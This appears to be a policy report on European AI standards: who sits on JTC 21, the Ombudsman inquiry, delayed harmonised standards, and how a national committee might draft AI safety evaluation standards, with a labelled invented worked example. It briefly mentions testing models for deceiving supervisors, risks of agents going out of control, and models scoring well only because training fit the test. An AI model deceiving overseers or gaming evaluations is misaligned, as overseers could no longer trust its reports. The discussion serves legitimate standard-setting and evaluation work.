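Denmark's national standards body holds JTC 21's secretariat. Sebastian Hallensleben, from Germany, was chair and Patrick Bezombes, from France, was vice-chair while the committee prepared many of its main drafts. The committee has five working groups, which cover strategy, operational aspects, engineering, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity. The operational group is one of the most important because it writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards (SBS), one of the four groups with EU grants, rather than from a national body.

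Under a 2022 amendment to the EU regulation on standardisation, only representatives of national standards bodies may accept or refuse a request from the Commission, start the projects it needs, or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The amendment mattered most for ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies are members and can vote directly. The Commission also left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it.

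The law therefore treats national representation as a protection against large foreign companies. This works only if those companies don't also dominate the mirror committees, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch.

Only a few national bodies publish lists of their AI committee members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. In France, 18% of members were academics and researchers and 4% came from civil society. In Britain, two of 89 members came from civil society and about a fifth from universities. The Dutch committee listed 52 members, 30 of them from industry, and included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

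Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The Irish national body held a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The European Commission responded to such criticism in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), explaining that a different national body hosts each plenary and chooses the venue, and that the next one took place at a university in Bath.

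The venue matters less than who heads the delegation. The head of a delegation can present the agreed national position with more or less enthusiasm, and usually has the time and standing to influence the committee before it agrees that position. But none of this shows that Microsoft determined any country's vote.

### Two counts of the members

No official list shows whom JTC 21's experts work for. Two groups have tried to find out, and their results seem to contradict each other.

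| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's inclusiveness task group |
|---|---|---|
| When | Around the end of 2024 | Questionnaire launched in March 2025 |
| Method | Searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people linked to JTC 21 | Asked the experts themselves |
| People covered | 143 | Number of replies not public |
| Result | 55% companies and consultancies, 16% academia and think tanks, 9% civil society | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half |

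The difference is smaller than it looks. Corporate Europe Observatory's 55% consists of 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies, in a sample of 143. If only seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, companies and consultancies would no longer have had a majority. A self-employed consultant could reasonably choose that description in a questionnaire, even if a technology company was paying for the work.

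Neither count covers every member. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57. If the committee has 200 members, companies and consultancies could make up between 39% of it (if none of the missing experts work for them) and 68% (if all of them do). Consultants who sell advice on AI standards have a good reason to mention JTC 21 online, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that people from some kinds of organisation are more likely to do so than others.

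The questionnaire may be biased in the other direction. A trade union representative chairs the task group that sent it out, and the experts who answered may have been those who care most about inclusiveness. The European Commission reported the result to the European Ombudsman without a response rate. In January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority, but said it had no official figures. The membership may have changed since then, but nobody has published data showing this.

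Outsiders can't check either count because the committee's online platform records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Members can see one another's contact details, and a company email address may show someone's employer, but not a consultant's clients. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who said what in a meeting. When Corporate Europe Observatory formally asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations in 2025, the Commission replied that it held no documents containing them.

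The platform could settle most of this dispute if it also recorded each expert's employer and, for consultants, the client who pays for the work.

### Company teams and lone academics

Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of who writes the text. Gornet's interviews show that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, because their employers can afford it. Academics and people from civil society often work alone and are frustrated by the struggle to find time and money.

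A team can divide the drafts among its members, attend working groups that meet at the same time, and agree on its arguments beforehand, while a lone academic has to choose which drafts to follow. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that in practice about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Even a national committee with a balanced membership of a hundred may send comments written by two companies.

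Employees of one company can also work together across national delegations. One expert, speaking anonymously, described hearing experts from seven countries give very similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European Consumer Organisation, said on the record that she had seen experts from one company support each other's comments while representing different countries. Coca-Cola's employees in several Codex delegations posed the same problem, but it is harder to spot in JTC 21 because other participants may know only an expert's name and country.

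Corporate Europe Observatory already opposed industry's role in the AI Act when it interviewed more than ten people, several of them anonymously. The accounts it gathered show that such coordination happens, but not how often. Gornet's finding is less dramatic but more reliable, because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions.

Civil society experts, who spoke actively in the working groups, also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. They included representatives of consumers, unions, small firms, equality bodies and children's rights, while the non-profit SaferAI took part through national delegations. Codex committees on food have rarely included so many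 public-interest groups.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked for the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor closely how standards bodies produce them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if the finished text is law, the public should be able to see how it was drafted.

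The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained thirteen questions. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it, a position she found hard to reconcile with the case law.

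In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail. Seven of its officials were registered as observers and advisers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen had reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. They found problems with the drafts' scope, their level of technical detail and how they fitted together. The Commission decided to use its own staff instead of outside consultants for the final check.

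It resisted more openness on legal grounds. It argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This is a defensible reading of a judgment about finished standards, but it means that the public has no right to the text until it is final. Before that, people outside the committee can see a draft only during the public enquiry.

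The Commission also refused to apply to JTC 21 the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and the committee needs their knowledge. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against requiring members to disclose them. The Commission did not commit to publishing the membership, saying only that it would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

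The Ombudsman was not fully satisfied and sent another letter in April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored the work, but pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public should have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to find out what legal means the Commission could use to require more openness.

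The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

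The decision clears only the Commission. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions and bodies, so she had no power to rule on whether JTC 21 was balanced. Her suggestions are not binding. But a national standards body can publish the members of its own AI committee now, without waiting for the Commission, as the French, British and Dutch lists show.

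### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The clearest example of the Commission's substantive review concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from SC 42, the worldwide AI committee. It sets out how an organisation should manage its work with AI through policies, responsibilities, records and audits. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert who works in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the United States and large technology companies had pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet this requirement.

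The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for two reasons. "Risk" in the standard means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The two management systems also have different aims. Hallensleben said the standard is about an organisation and its processes, while the Act is about products.

Suppose the developer of an X-ray system finds that it misses more tumours in patients over 80 than in younger ones. If the developer manages the risk to itself, it compares the cost of lawsuits and lost sales with the cost of fixing the system, and may decide not to fix it. Under the Act, it has to start from the harm to the patients. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of how a system affects individuals and society, but the organisation uses the result to manage its own risks, so a company could follow the standard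 carefully and still not comply with the Act.

Experts in the two committees knew each other's work well. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor on the same subject. According to the expert who works in both, nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 had to use it for a regulation. European national bodies take part in SC 42 and could have objected, but their mirror committees were reviewing a voluntary standard for managers and had little reason to ask whether its definitions would suit a law that did not yet exist.

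In the end JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286. Its experts worked line by line, keeping to the international text where they could and departing from it where the AI Act required. The argument delayed the start of this work by more than a year.

Whether to import an international standard depends on its purpose. A method for measuring how often a neural network fails can serve a regulator and a manufacturer equally well, because the measurement doesn't depend on who bears the harm. A standard that sets out which risks to accept is harder to import. Only requirements can support a presumption of conformity, and the expert who works in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying often reduced ISO and IEC texts to recommendations.

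The Commission expects some international standards to fit the AI Act, partly because European experts helped to write them with European law in mind. ISO and the IEC are leading the work on a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, which JTC 21 follows as part of its own programme. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of JTC 21's projects were highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC texts.

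The dispute is also one of the few cases in JTC 21 where outsiders can compare what large companies apparently wanted with what they got. The companies lost on the legal status of ISO/IEC 42001, which is evidence against the idea that they control the committee. But the Commission could refuse to cite the standard, and nobody has that power over ISO. A purely international committee would probably have kept the same text.

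The companies partly succeeded, because CEN and CENELEC sent ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry in November 2025 so that they could adopt it unchanged as a European standard. ETUC explained that the ISO standard doesn't cover all of the Act's requirements and that EN 18286 should become the harmonised standard. Europe may therefore have two standards on managing AI, only one of them written to meet Article 17. If a hospital buys an AI system, the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that the developer complies with that article.

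### The late standards

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, because the rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. By the autumn of 2025, no draft harmonised standard had reached the public enquiry. The dispute over quality management explains only part of the delay. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. The drafters of the risk management standard were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider how they had dealt with comments. The drafters of the cybersecurity standard had to rewrite their text after the Commission found that it did not meet the conditions for citation.

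In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, on which the national standards bodies sit, took two emergency measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments before the enquiry. The boards also decided to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. Countries still vote in the enquiry, so this doesn't conflict with the rule that national bodies must take the decision.

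The boards had consulted the four groups with EU grants, and a few people can usually finish a text faster than fifty. But choosing people who are "already active" favours those with time, who on Gornet's evidence are more often employees of large companies than academics. It also reduces the influence of a mirror committee whose expert isn't in the small group, because that expert can no longer argue over each sentence as it is written.

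The Commission had told the Ombudsman that anyone could comment during the public enquiry. Without a final vote, however, those comments can't change the first version unless enough countries vote no.

The work has fallen behind schedule. ETUC's newsletter set out the plans in December 2025, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports where the work stood on 10 July 2026.

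| Standard | Plan in December 2025 | Position on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Enquiry until 22 January | Approved in the final vote |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft ready in mid-December | Enquiry until 30 July |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry from 23 January | Enquiry until 20 August |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Enquiry from 11 February | Not on the Danish list |
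| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Comments settled by end of January | Enquiry until 30 July |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Working draft around the new year | With the Commission; enquiry due in September |
| Data quality and governance (prEN 18284) | Working draft around the new year | With the Commission; enquiry due in September |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | Working draft open for comment | Enquiry finished; another vote to follow |
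| Computer vision taxonomy (prEN 18288) | Working draft open for comment | Enquiry until 16 July |

CEN and CENELEC still held a final vote on the quality management standard, and Danish Standards expected another on computer vision. CEN and CENELEC's target for the delayed standards was the last quarter of 2026. If the enquiries on bias and data opened in September and lasted the usual twelve weeks, they ended in late November at the earliest, which left about a month to publish the standards on time.

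Four enquiries, on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and a taxonomy, overlapped in July 2026, during the summer holidays. A company with a team could give each draft to a different person, but a mirror committee that relied on one or two academics had to comment on all four. Some national deadlines also fell before the European one.

EU legislators also postponed the law's high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that they apply only once standards and other support were available. The Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council approved in 2026, sets fixed dates instead. The rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, a year later.

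Fixed dates are the better solution. If the law had waited for the standards, anyone could have postponed it by slowing down the committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees already suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and a shortage of experts and the difficulty of the subject could explain the delay. Whatever the cause, slow drafting did help to postpone the law.

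The new dates also weaken the case for the emergency measures. When the technical boards agreed to skip the final vote, the rules were due to apply in less than ten months. Companies still need the standards well before December 2027 to prepare, but a national standards body could now reasonably ask the boards to restore the final vote on the drafts that attract the most serious comments, and to let the working groups deal with those comments before publication.

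## Running a national committee for AI safety evaluation standards

JTC 21's standards mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In AI safety evaluation, testers check a model or system for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or failure of its safeguards. They might test whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive the people supervising it. Standards for such testing are at an early stage, so a mirror committee that starts now can still influence their scope and first drafts.

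### What exists already

SC 42, the international AI standards committee, is writing a series on testing AI called ISO/IEC 42119. ISO (2025) published part 2, an overview that applies existing software-testing standards to AI, in November 2025. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* lists what seems to be the same project, under a different number, at the pre-draft stage in January 2022. If so, the overview took nearly four years.

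Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from Serbia's national standards body, lists 15 April 2025 as the project's registration date and shows no later stage. Part 8 covers systems that generate text. Singapore proposed it and hosted SC 42's plenary in April 2026, as SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* and InDiplomacy (2026) reported. ISO lists part 8 as an approved project with a working group draft.

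The proposal for part 8, on BSI's page for *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, combines red teaming with benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method). It sets objectives for a good assessment but no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts.

All three parts are Technical Specifications, which ISO and the IEC use while a subject is still developing. Only the committee's P-members vote on them, and two-thirds of the votes must be in favour. A country that only observes SC 42 therefore can't vote on parts 7 and 8.

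In the United States, NIST has been issuing voluntary guidelines. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. A second draft, AI 200-2, describes a four-stage method organisations can use to design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gave 6 October as the deadline for comments on that draft. NIST has also published a report on statistical models for benchmark results, announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

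NIST's "zero drafts" are a more direct route to ISO. NIST collects public comments on an early text and then hands it to a standards body. NIST says its zero draft on testing will go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If the committee adopts it, the Americans will arrive with an opening draft, an advantage that Büthe and Mattli's theory predicts for early movers. NIST has decided that the draft will offer a general framework rather than focus on specific testing methods. The first zero draft, released in July 2026, covered a different subject, AI documentation (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026).

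Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which are state bodies with their own technical staff. Some of these institutes test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate in a network founded in November 2024, which has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, gives outside evaluators practical advice on tests that a computer can score. It leaves out several kinds of test that matter most for safety. For some of these, the Network refers readers to other work, including a protocol by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and suggestions from the research institute RAND.

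| Kind of test | What it asks | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Can the model do a fixed set of tasks? | Network advice; AI 800-2 (draft); part 8 (in progress) |
| Red teaming | Can an attacker get round the safeguards? | Parts 7 and 8 (in progress) |
| Agent test | What does the model do in a long task with tools? | AI 800-2 (draft); METR's protocol |
| Uplift study | Does the model help people more than a web search would? | RAND's suggestions |
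| Propensity test | How likely is the model to misbehave? | The Network names none |

The text closest to law is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, dated July 2025 (Nannini, Smith et al., *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Its safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result isn't caused by a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (another tester would get the same result). The code applies only in the EU.

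### Secret evidence and fast-changing models

A few AI developers own much of the best evidence about dangerous AI abilities and share it with a few evaluators, whereas a mirror committee for electric plugs can buy a plug and test it.

METR had far more access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, than a standards committee is likely to get. Yet METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

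On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of that report and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A committee with only the public report could not have examined the evidence for both views.

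Secrecy is not always this severe. Earlier in 2026 METR assessed the risk of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except where noted. The difference may be because evidence about research methods is more valuable to competitors than evidence about risk.

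More openness would not solve everything, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A good score might only show that training taught the model to do well on that kind of test. Cotra concludes that people can't develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment.

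Models also change faster than standards. METR's report on the four companies covers four weeks, while ISO allows three years for a project. If a developer releases a major model every six months, it will release six during a three-year project. Nannini and colleagues found that researchers published new classifications of attacks on AI agents too late for JTC 21's cybersecurity drafts.

A committee should standardise practices that are likely to outlast a particular AI model, such as how testers plan a test, keep records and report uncertainty. It then risks producing only general principles, as Gornet found in JTC 21. To avoid this, the standard can require testers to leave a record that someone else can check.

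### Whom to invite

It is better for the committee's secretary to list the knowledge that the committee needs, publish an open call, and then approach people only for the missing subjects. Relying on an open call and admitting everyone who meets the criteria is fair, but it mostly brings in people whose employers will pay for their time. If she only approaches people herself, she can fill gaps faster but may end up with a committee of acquaintances, like Britain's early nominees to the IPCC.

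A committee on AI safety evaluation should include people who run tests at developers and at independent evaluators, and staff from the national safety institute if there is one. It also needs specialists in the dangers being tested for. A virologist can judge whether a model's answer would help someone in a laboratory, which a software engineer probably can't. Hospitals, banks and insurers should be represented because they rely on test reports and will notice when a report is no use to them. Consumer groups and unions can speak for people who never see the reports.

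A company may send several people, but the committee should count their votes as one, as Canada does, and treat the company's subsidiaries as part of the same organisation.

Some members will need funding. Under the earlier cost assumptions, funding three members without an employer to support them would cost about $43,000 over three years, roughly half what it would cost to fund one expert who also works internationally.

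People without time for a committee seat can still comment on drafts. On NIST's draft AI 800-2, civil rights groups sent their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into the reliability of AI agents. In Britain, the page for BSI's *PD ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025) has a public comment form. Open comments take little work to collect, but commenters don't hear the discussion or vote. They may not see what others wrote either. NIST, for example, does not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2. A mirror committee that takes open comments should publish them with its replies, unless they quote a confidential draft.

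### What members disclose

The simplest disclosure rule is to have members name their employers, which JTC 21's platform doesn't record. But this wouldn't show who pays a consultant or funds a professor's laboratory.

A stricter rule would exclude anyone with a financial interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar condition for outside evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That makes sense for an evaluator judging one company, but a mirror committee that applied it to every member would lose many of the people who know how the tests work.

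A reasonable compromise is for all members to disclose their employer, their main sources of income, any shares in AI developers, and whether their work depends on a developer's permission to test its models. An evaluator may avoid disagreeing with a company that could withdraw access, even if the company pays them nothing. The chair and anyone who drafts the national comments should hold no shares in AI developers. Consultants who have promised their clients confidentiality could give the clients' names to the secretary and publish only a category, such as "large AI developer".

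### How the committee uses confidential knowledge

Some members will know things that they can't tell the others. The committee could rely only on public evidence, which keeps the discussion open but leaves out some of the best knowledge. It could ask everyone to sign a confidentiality agreement, but a folder shared by thirty volunteers is not a secure place for dangerous material. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but a mirror committee would probably have weaker defences.

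Test questions also lose their value if developers see them, because a model can learn the answers in training. The committee should therefore standardise how an organisation runs a secret test and leave the questions out of the standard. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, started in July 2026, in which NIST keeps the test data away from developers. Data owners can also submit their own private datasets (Bordoloi, 2026). The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so the programme is a working example of the method but not yet of testing for dangerous abilities.

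A committee member may want a particular number in the standard but say that the reasons are secret. METR's redaction rules suggest a way to handle this. The member could put the conclusion in writing, describe what kind of evidence is being withheld, and state whether the conclusion depends on it. If the national safety institute has access to the evidence, it can confirm or dispute the conclusion without revealing details.

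An unconfirmed claim is a good reason to investigate, but after Dual EC's unexplained constants, a committee shouldn't put a number into the text on the basis of one.

### Whom to nominate

The committee could nominate an engineer who works for an AI developer to the international working group. She would know how models behave, and her employer could spare her. An independent evaluator has compared models from several companies but may need those companies' goodwill. Academics are freer to disagree, but they often work alone.

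*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) suggests that institutes advise their national standards bodies and supply experts to SC 42's working groups. National standards bodies mostly lack deep expertise in AI, so they depend on domestic advisers, who may all come from industry. An institute could give them technical advice in the public interest, though many institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to do so. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) describes government agencies as one set of stakeholders among many in the American system, so an institute there can't dictate the national position.

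If the country can afford it, the committee should nominate two people with different employers, at least one of them from outside the AI industry, and require a report within two weeks of each meeting, as Canada does. It can also offer an editor, as NIST does for SC 42's project on reporting AI incidents.

The secretary should check which other groups in the country are involved. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* assigns red teaming to a German group on trustworthiness. The international drafting takes place in a working group that SC 42 shares with JTC 1's subcommittee 7, so a country's mirror committee for subcommittee 7 may also have an interest in the text.

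### When to propose work

The best argument for waiting is that the science isn't ready. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, describes evaluation as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. It cites the UK's institute, which has stated that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. If a standard adopted a poor method, companies might keep using it because it was the standard.

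A country that delays proposing standards doesn't stop the others, and both Singapore and the United States are already preparing texts. NIST considers terminology and testing methods urgent and ready for standardisation, but says datasets for testing need more scientific work first. A mirror committee could use the same distinction and propose a standard for reporting test results now, while leaving the content of biological weapons tests to specialists.

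Making the text a Technical Specification also helps, because it shows that the committee considers the subject unsettled. Fort notes that ISO and the IEC typically revise standards every five years, though a committee may start a revision at any time. For AI testing, the proposer should ask SC 42, before the first edition comes out, to agree to review it early.

### How to vote

While the draft is still open to comment, the committee should decide what would make it vote no. If it waits for the ballot, members can fit their reasons to the result they want, and those who join late will have more influence, as happened in the OOXML votes.

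A national committee has particularly good reason to vote against a safety evaluation standard if the text would let a company present a passed test as proof that its model is safe, or if it sets a threshold that nobody can explain. A text that is merely incomplete usually deserves a yes, because even modest reporting rules would make results easier to compare, and the next edition can add more.

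Only P-members vote on a Technical Specification, so a divided committee that abstains affects the result more than it would in a ballot of the full membership.

### One clause, from comment to ballot

In this invented example, a national AI committee has 30 members, and its secretary has asked each member who employs them and who mainly funds their work.

| Employer | Members | Mainly funded by AI developers |
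|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 8 | 8 |
| Companies that use AI | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluators and testing laboratories | 5 | 2 |
| Consultancies | 4 | 2 |
| Universities | 3 | 1 |
| Government and the safety institute | 3 | 0 |
| Consumer groups and unions | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 13 |

Developers employ 27% of the members and fund 43% of them.

SC 42 sends out a committee draft on testing models for dangerous abilities. One clause reads: "Testers should make reasonable efforts to draw out the model's abilities." Specialists call this capability elicitation. A model may fail a task it can do because the prompt was confusing, it had too little time to reason, or its safeguards made it refuse. A tester who doesn't try again may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

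Suppose the safety institute has 200 tasks on finding weaknesses in computer networks, and the law demands extra precautions for a model that solves at least 30% of them. Testers try a model on 50 of the tasks. With ordinary prompts, it solves 6, or 12%. After the testers improve the prompts and allow more reasoning, it solves 21, or 42%. The same model can therefore be reported as far below the limit or above it, depending on how carefully it is tested.

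A careful tester can still get too high a score if she improves her prompts on the same 50 tasks that she reports, because the prompts may fit only those tasks. The Network calls this failure to keep the data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends using a few tasks to explore, 70–80% to improve the method and 20–30% for the final result. The institute's testers therefore use 4 tasks to explore, 146 to improve the method and the remaining 50 for the final score. With so few final tasks, the margin of error around the 42% score is about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could still be below 30%.

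The members send 14 comments on the clause. An evaluator, citing confidential tests, wants at least 200 hours of expert work on each model. Several developers want to keep the current wording, "reasonable efforts", because they say a fixed number would drive out small testing firms and soon be out of date. The safety institute wants to know whether the safeguards were on during the test. A professor asks for separate tasks, and a consumer group wants reports to show how hard the testers tried.

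The secretary asks the evaluator to describe the evidence for the 200 hours. The safety institute has seen some of it and confirms that scores keep rising after the first few days, but can't confirm the figure. The chair drops the number and proposes a stopping rule:

"The tester shall keep improving prompts, tools and settings until three successive changes bring no gain larger than the margin of error, or shall report why the work ended earlier. The tester shall report each change and its effect, and whether safeguards were active. Final results shall come only from tasks not used for these improvements."

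Two developers object that publishing prompts that defeat safeguards would help attackers. The committee agrees that the public report will give the number of changes and their effects, while the tester keeps the prompts and shows them to the regulator on request. The consumer group points out that a lazy tester could choose three weak changes and stop. Nobody finds wording that prevents this, so the chair records the objection in the minutes.

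When the chair asks for views, 19 members support the comment, 4 oppose it, 3 abstain and 4 don't reply. Of the 13 members whom developers fund, 8 support it, 3 oppose it and 2 abstain. The other members support it by 11 to 1. Since both groups support it, the result does not depend on how the committee classifies its consultants. The country submits the comment, along with an agreed fallback. It will vote no if the final text doesn't require separate tasks and a record of changes, but it can accept a weaker stopping rule.

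In the working group, experts from several countries argue that their laboratories can't afford an open-ended search. The group keeps the separate tasks and the record as requirements but makes the stopping rule a recommendation. Following its fallback position, the national committee votes yes and asks again for the next edition to make the rule a requirement. Of SC 42's P-members, 22 vote for the text, 7 vote against and 6 abstain. The text passes with 76% of the votes cast.

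### Measures an outsider can check

The secretary can publish statistics about the committee without revealing a confidential draft. Four are especially useful, and the examples here use more invented numbers from the same committee.

| Measure | Result | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members by employer and by funder | Developers: 27% and 43% | One group has a majority on either count | Few independent specialists exist |
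| Origin of accepted comments | Developer-funded members wrote 7 of 14 comments, and 3 of the 6 that the country submitted | One side's comments succeed far more often, without technical reasons | That side writes better comments |
| Turnover | 6 of 30 joined in the past year | Many join just before a ballot, or nobody new joins for years | The subject became controversial, or is highly specialised |
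| Recorded dissent | Objections in 5 of 12 ballots | No objections in a whole year | The drafts were routine |

The origin of comments is the measure closest to the test for capture described earlier, but also the easiest to misread. When only six comments succeed, one more or fewer from any group changes its share by about 17 percentage points, so an outsider should add up the figures over several drafts. They should also ask why comments were refused, because a simple count gives a corrected comma the same weight as a new safety requirement.

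A national body might also try to improve its figures without improving the committee. For example, it could recruit charities that never attend or record trivial objections as dissent. Publishing attendance and the number of comments from each group would expose the first practice, but someone would have to read the minutes to detect the second.

If a national body won't publish these figures, a journalist or a member of parliament can ask for them by category, without names or draft text. Confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse such a request.

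### The case for writing the standards elsewhere

Even a well-run mirror committee may be the wrong place for this work. Fort compares three models for the role of safety institutes in standard-setting and judges each by how quickly it can respond, how legitimate other countries will find it and how much expertise it has.

| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
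| Institutes of the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies and the EU | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| SC 42, with institutes advising the national bodies | Low | High | Low |

ISO is the worst place for urgent work when judged on testing expertise, secrecy, price and speed. National AI institutes employ people who test models, and the American one has voluntary agreements with developers to examine models before release. Institutes can also keep dangerous material secret more easily than a committee of volunteers can. Their advice is free, while ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for its overview of AI testing. If the science changes every few months, institutes that can revise their advice as often have an advantage over ISO, which takes three years.

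Consortia and regulators have some advantages over standards committees. A consortium brings together the companies that hold the data, without waiting for dozens of countries to agree. The EU published its code for general-purpose models about a year after adopting the AI Act, while JTC 21 was still working on most of its high-risk standards two years after the Act. A regulator can also order a company to hand over evidence, which a standards committee cannot do.

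Fort's scores are judgments, and the low mark for SC 42's expertise is too harsh. It reflects the knowledge of the national standards bodies, but the experts they appoint do the drafting and may come from the same institutes and companies. The institutes' record on speed is also mixed so far. The Network published its advice on automated tests twenty months after its founding, compared with four years for ISO's overview, but the advice is narrower and leaves out red teaming and agents.

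Institutes also have trouble staying independent. If they test models under voluntary agreements, a developer can threaten to stop cooperating. Governments can also change an institute's purpose at any time, as the Network's new name suggests. ISO's rules change slowly, which is a drawback when the subject is moving quickly but helps when a government loses interest.

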